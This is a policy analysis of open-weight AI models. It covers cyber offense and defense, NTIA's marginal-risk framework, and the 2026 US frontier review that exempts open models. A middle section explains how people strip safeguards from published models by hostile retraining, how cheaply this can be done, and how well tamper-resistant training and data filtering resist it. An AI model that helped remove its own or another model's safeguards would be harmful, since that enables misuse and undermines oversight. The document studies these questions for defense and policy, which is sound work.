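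Developers cannot recall old copies of software or of open-weight models. Faulty software mostly endangers the people who run it, which gives them a reason to install a fix. But the danger from a model may come from the person running it, and a criminal who has a model with weak safeguards will not replace it with a safer version.

Even honest users may not get the fix. Tse and colleagues point out that an update to an open model works only if the developers who built on the model adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for everyone. A company that has fine-tuned an open model may have to repeat that work on the new version and test its product again.

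### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Experts disagree about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that the outcome is not predetermined and that the advantage will probably vary from tool to tool, depending on how people develop and deploy them.

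Open weights give attackers and defenders the same model, but defenders have some advantages in using it. They can run it on their own private code and network records, which attackers usually lack. They also don't risk a closed provider cutting them off or its safeguards blocking a legitimate attack simulation.

Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders need time to fix it. Suppose a new model lets anyone find a certain flaw in the software that runs water pumps within a week. The software's maker needs a month to write and test a fix, and a small utility needs five more months to install it, because it can stop the pumps only during planned maintenance. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the utility is exposed for six months. If the maker gets the model seven months before the attackers do, the utility is never exposed to attackers who rely on the model.

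Defenders may not get that long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. With a four-month head start, the utility in the example would still be exposed for two months.

A head start like this is possible only if the model stays closed for a while. On July 14, 2026, the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to tell federal agencies and companies about threats and how to fix them, S&P Global reported. Z.AI tried to combine early access with openness when it released GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights last.

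Many defenders will need more than a model to secure their systems. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, identifies smaller businesses, water and power utilities, and volunteers who maintain open-source software as weak points. It recommends that large technology companies help secure them, including by providing tools. A utility with no security staff gains little from open weights, while a criminal group with skilled hackers may gain a lot.

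The signatories are right that defenders need capable models, but it does not follow that giving everyone the same models makes defenders safer. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which would make the question more pressing.

### Safeguards that people can remove

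The main objection to the argument is that people can remove the safeguards from a published model. Casper and colleagues report that developers have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Most people who misuse open-weight models do not need to know how to alter them because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. The safeguards on larger models also tend to hold back more dangerous abilities.

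The developer of an open model cannot watch for misuse, so it has to rely on whatever protection it can build into the weights. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal. They often measure this resistance in training steps, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The first two rows below come from Casper and colleagues' review, and the third comes from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

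| Safeguard | What the developer does | How much hostile retraining it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training and unlearning | Trains the finished model to refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge | Often only dozens of steps |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Tries to make those changes harder to undo | About several hundred steps in tests by other teams |
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training begins | Up to 10,000 steps |

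The developers of the methods in the second row often reported much better results than other teams could confirm. *TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers have proposed dozens of defenses but tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. Some of the more durable defenses also made models less knowledgeable and less fluent.

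Data filtering looks more promising. O'Brien and colleagues searched their training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. In one version, they removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they had a second model review some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

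Their models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the test used harmless questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question. Adding a second safeguard to filtering helped, but none of the tested defenses withstood retraining and supplied information together. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so the results may depend on how developers filter.

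Even 10,000 steps of retraining may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be harder. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one too much trouble for most people.

Filtering is also least suited to cybersecurity, where the argument about defenders matters most. A developer can leave out much of the riskiest biology and still have a useful general model. But finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A model without that knowledge would be little use to attackers or defenders, and a published model with it will help both.

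### Hedlin's case for American leadership

In a Tech Policy Press essay published on September 24, 2026, as China's president visited the White House, Hedlin argued that safety is a reason for America to lead in open models. The essay combines NTIA's idea that openness can serve safety with the White House's hope that the world will build on American models. NTIA came close to this argument in 2024, when it suggested that American open models might spread American safety and security protections.

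Hedlin notes that most capable open models are Chinese and are spreading to other countries. If the United States banned open weights, people would keep using these models. American closed models could not replace them, because closed models often cost more and users cannot modify them. The United States has many safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so Hedlin thinks it is well placed to develop better safeguards. It could spread these safeguards by building them into its own open models and by sharing the methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

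Hedlin also expects American open models to make an agreement with China easier. If the United States proposed safety rules for advanced open models but had no such models itself, China might suspect an attempt to hold back its AI industry. If both countries had such models, both would give something up by agreeing. This argument does not depend on anyone inventing better safeguards, but two governments with successful open models might both be reluctant to restrict them.

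The rest of the case depends on better safeguards and on who uses the models that have them. A company that wants a reliable assistant may choose a safer American model, but a criminal will choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. As long as Chinese open models are about as capable and easier to misuse, safer American ones will do little to stop deliberate harm. Hedlin's argument therefore depends on Chinese developers adopting the new methods or falling well behind.

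There are signs that Chinese developers will adopt these safety methods. In a joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend data filtering as one of the most durable defenses. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, gave feedback on the framework, according to its acknowledgments. This supports Hedlin's hope that safety methods can spread between countries, but it also shows that published research can spread them without America leading in open models. A successful large American model might still persuade developers who doubt results from small experimental ones.

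Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. This would give companies a financial reason to publish strong models, which the Action Plan did not. But the result would depend heavily on the safety standard, and researchers have not agreed on how to test whether safeguards resist removal. The government could pay for powerful models that anyone can make dangerous if the standard is too weak, or might find that no capable model qualifies if it is too strict.

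Hedlin also suggests that agencies that need customized or self-hosted models should prefer secure American open ones, and that companies with leading closed models should consider selling American open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs. Such sales would help open models catch up, but they could also shorten the period in which only closed models have the most advanced hacking abilities. Defenders would then have less time to fix flaws before attackers can find them.

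## Openness on condition that risks stay low

Someone who doubts that open weights make AI safer can still support publishing them, as long as the added risk is small and someone keeps checking that it stays small. NTIA took this position in 2024, advising the government to leave developers free to publish weights for the time being, measure the risks, and restrict some models if the risks grew too large. This position is easier to defend than the claim that openness improves safety, but it requires more of the government, which has to measure the risks and be willing to act on the results.

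In 2025 the White House kept the freedom to release open-weight models but left out the condition that risks stay low. Officials brought back parts of that condition in 2026, as they grew worried about models that can hack, but so far they have applied those parts to closed models and exempted open ones.

### What counts as marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

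1. Open weights make the risk greater than it would be if the developers of similar models kept them closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the study's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. Future open models would add to the risk, beyond what people can already do with published weights.

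The 2024 case for openness depended largely on the second condition. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It was unsure how much open models would help hackers, who could already download attack tools such as Metasploit for free. But the condition also excludes some real harm. The open models people use to make sexual images of children are mostly too small to meet the definition, so larger models add marginal risk only if they make the problem worse.

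The third condition makes the risk of a release depend on what other developers have already published. Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and researchers measure how many an unskilled criminal could complete with different tools:

| What the criminal uses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Search engine and ordinary hacking tools | 20 |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards and account checks | 35 |
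| Best open model already published | 50 |
| New open model, not yet published | 60 |

The new model would let the criminal complete 40 more tasks than ordinary tools do, but its marginal risk is only 10 tasks, because a published model already allows 50. If a company in another country publishes a model that allows 58 the week before the new model's release, the marginal risk falls to 2, although the new model is just as dangerous.

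This is a reasonable way to judge whether holding back one model would protect anyone, but a poor guide to a series of releases. If the government allowed every release that added no more than 10 tasks, developers could go from 50 tasks to 90 in four releases. A limit on the total, such as 75 tasks, would stop them after the second release, but only if developers in other countries observed it too.

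### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It recommended building that ability in three steps.

Officials would first collect evidence, through audits, research and a list of specific risks. Each risk would have indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible.

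Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models gaining it. Restrictions on weights work best during that time.

The last step was to act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government could ban a model, or let the public use it only through a hosted service. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and reduce the harm in other ways, such as with better filters for fraudulent emails.

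NTIA illustrated the process with a grid for one risk, that AI will let more people make a weapon. The responsible agency would find out how much training someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to buy the materials. This is a shortened version:

| Source of materials | Average person can make it | Takes a specialized master's degree | Takes a specialized doctorate |
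|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning services | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning services | Restrict materials or fine-tuning services |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning services | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
| Heavily regulated supplier | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

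The grid concerns what people can do in total, not how much each release adds, so a series of releases that each add little would eventually cross a line. Under the grid, publishing weights can also become more or less acceptable for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if the government regulated the sale of a key chemical more heavily, it might no longer need to restrict a model that helps people with master's degrees.

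But NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and set no thresholds, so developers and officials had no agreed test result at which the government would object. The one number NTIA had inherited, the "tens of billions of parameters" in Biden's order, was already out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the order's definition, beat Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on several tests. NTIA listed ten factors that might make a better threshold, including the computing power used in training, the number of users and measured performance on particular tasks.

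### Evidence that arrives too late

The biggest weakness of the approach, which NTIA itself pointed out, is that evidence of danger "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". By then, the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it.

NTIA's solution was to test leading closed models and treat the results as a forecast for open ones. How well this works depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the lag seems to be short. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that it was four to seven months for cyber capabilities. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in general ability.

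Suppose government testers notice a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model on the day it comes out, and need a month to confirm it. By the British estimate, officials would have three to six months left before open models could do the same. Biden's order had given officials 270 days, almost nine months, just to study open weights and report back. To act within the time left, a government would need thresholds and legal powers in place beforehand.

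Even a government that acted quickly might find little to restrict. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the first open model with a dangerous capability will probably be one whose release American law cannot prevent. After that, a similar American model would add little marginal risk. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was roughly level with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's coding tests. If the two are also roughly level at hacking, a reviewer applying NTIA's third condition would probably have let Amazon publish Ergo. The condition would mainly restrain an American developer that was about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

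Developers can also test their models for danger before publishing them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it tried to retrain gpt-oss for harmful purposes. Such a test partly solves the problem of late evidence, because it measures the altered model that criminals might make as well as the one the developer plans to publish. But OpenAI's test shows only what its own staff could achieve, and someone with better methods or data might later achieve more. OpenAI also decided for itself how much danger was acceptable, a decision NTIA had wanted the government to make.

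### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024 NTIA expected the AI Safety Institute to do much of the testing, before and after companies released their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, but the testing continued. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

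CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models provided some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted for open models. But CAISI did them after the developers had released the weights, and the published findings do not seem tied to any level of risk at which the government would act. The evaluations are more useful for warning customers about Chinese models than for deciding whether a developer should release a new model.

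NTIA had argued that developers should be free to publish weights, but that test results could end that freedom. The White House's 2025 Action Plan treats publication and testing as separate policies. It leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer and asks CAISI to test frontier models, but it does not say what should happen if CAISI finds a model dangerous and the developer plans to publish its weights.

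### The 2026 order and the unpublished framework

Trump was reluctant to go further. On May 21, 2026, he declined to sign an order on testing, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported. He signed a revised version on June 2. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That description overlooks CAISI's agreements from the month before.

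The June order includes a threshold, which NTIA had only recommended. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability, measured by the classified benchmarks, reaches a certain level. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can help the government choose the trusted partners who get early access. But because the White House ruled out using these provisions for mandatory licensing, the order itself would give officials no power to stop a release if a test went badly.

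The administration completed the framework for these tests in early August and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. It has not published the text, so the details come from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The framework includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

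Participation is voluntary, so an exemption means that the government does not ask to see a model, not that it has waived a legal duty. Xinhua reported, however, that some in the industry thought releasing a model without a review was risky.

Press accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for American companies' models. The Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网) cited a Bloomberg report that officials had said Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either, in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* ("Silicon Valley told that Chinese open-weight models will not need US safety tests", 2026). If the framework covers only closed models, as Axios reported, both accounts are correct. The difference hardly matters in practice, since Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer for testing.

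### For and against the exemption

The White House had not explained the exemption when Tech Brew reported on it, so the case for it has to be put together from officials' other remarks and from outside experts.

Much of that case depends on open models being less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that they did not yet match the top American models. If so, the government can learn most of what it needs from testing closed models, as NTIA had argued. Officials also privately acknowledged that requiring tests of up to 30 days could hold back AI development, according to a WIRED report cited in the Chinese news site ifeng's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) ("White House said to shift toward wider AI oversight, with open models included"). An American developer that waited a month while a Chinese competitor published immediately could lose users without making anyone safer.

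The exemption may also have been meant to protect competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese models, as quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office hosted the August meeting, praised open models at a conference in Las Vegas around the same time. He also said that any regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed, 观察者网 reported. That argument applies to binding rules for all models, so it does not explain why only closed ones should be tested.

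The main argument against the exemption is that a review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. Such a review is also no harder to carry out for an open model, because its weights are as private as a closed model's until the developer publishes them. The developer could keep them in the same secure environment and log access to them. NTIA had recommended testing some models before release because their weights would become public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to 观察者网, though nearly the whole American technology industry opposed this.

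The exemption also lets a company avoid the review by choosing the less reversible kind of release. Few companies are likely to do this with their best models, because they would lose most of the income from selling access. But a developer that is behind its competitors has less income to lose, and may want the attention that publishing a strong model would bring.

Open developers might not benefit from the exemption either. Some officials worried about a double standard in which businesses avoid open models, even cheaper ones, because they lack the government approval that closed models have. This could make American companies less willing to develop open models. Open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so they may not know what would end the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that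 officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but no good reason to hide how the program works.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, made the less convincing argument that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, pointed out that a program based on voluntary cooperation was never going to suit Chinese models. Including American open models in the program would not have slowed Chinese ones down, and might have helped them slightly.

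The exemption is easy to defend for an open model no more capable than those already available. For what would be the world's most capable open model, the arguments about delay and competition have to outweigh the possibility of irreversible harm, and nobody in the administration has publicly argued that they do.

### How long the exemption might last

Officials seem to regard the exemption as temporary. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell. About a week later, a White House official told WIRED that this would probably happen within months. In ifeng's retelling, open models would be tested before release once they had the same "frontier" capabilities as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

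The official's position is close to NTIA's argument. Developers are free to publish for now, officials watch what open models can do, and models above a certain level of capability are no longer exempt from review. The consequence is milder, since NTIA had considered restricting weights and the official spoke only of tests in a voluntary program. But the position is more specific than anything NTIA proposed, because the official named models that can serve as a benchmark.

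A lot depends on what "frontier" means. If it means what Mythos and GPT-5.6 could do in August 2026, open models should match both by about mid-March 2027 at the latest, assuming a lag of four to seven months. If it means the best closed models at any given time, open models that stay a few months behind will never reach it, even if they become far more dangerous than anything available in 2026. The phrase "state-of-the-art" in the August framework suggests a moving standard. The June order's threshold for hacking ability could be fixed, but it is secret. A fixed standard makes much more sense for safety, since the existence of a stronger model elsewhere does not protect a water utility from an attack.

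The order on "super intelligence" and the industry accord that the White House unveiled on September 29 do not appear to have settled the matter. Two weeks later, the framework was still secret and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

Officials have considered much stronger measures for Chinese open models. In 2025 they discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. Security officials also considered publishing advice against using them. These conditions on openness would have applied to models because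 they were Chinese, whether or not a test showed they were dangerous, whereas NTIA's applied to any model that added enough risk.

Conditional openness lost ground in 2025 and has only partly recovered. The government now tests closed American models before release and studies Chinese open models after release, so it has more of the evidence NTIA wanted than it did in 2024. But it has no public rule for using that evidence to decide when an American developer should not publish a model's weights.
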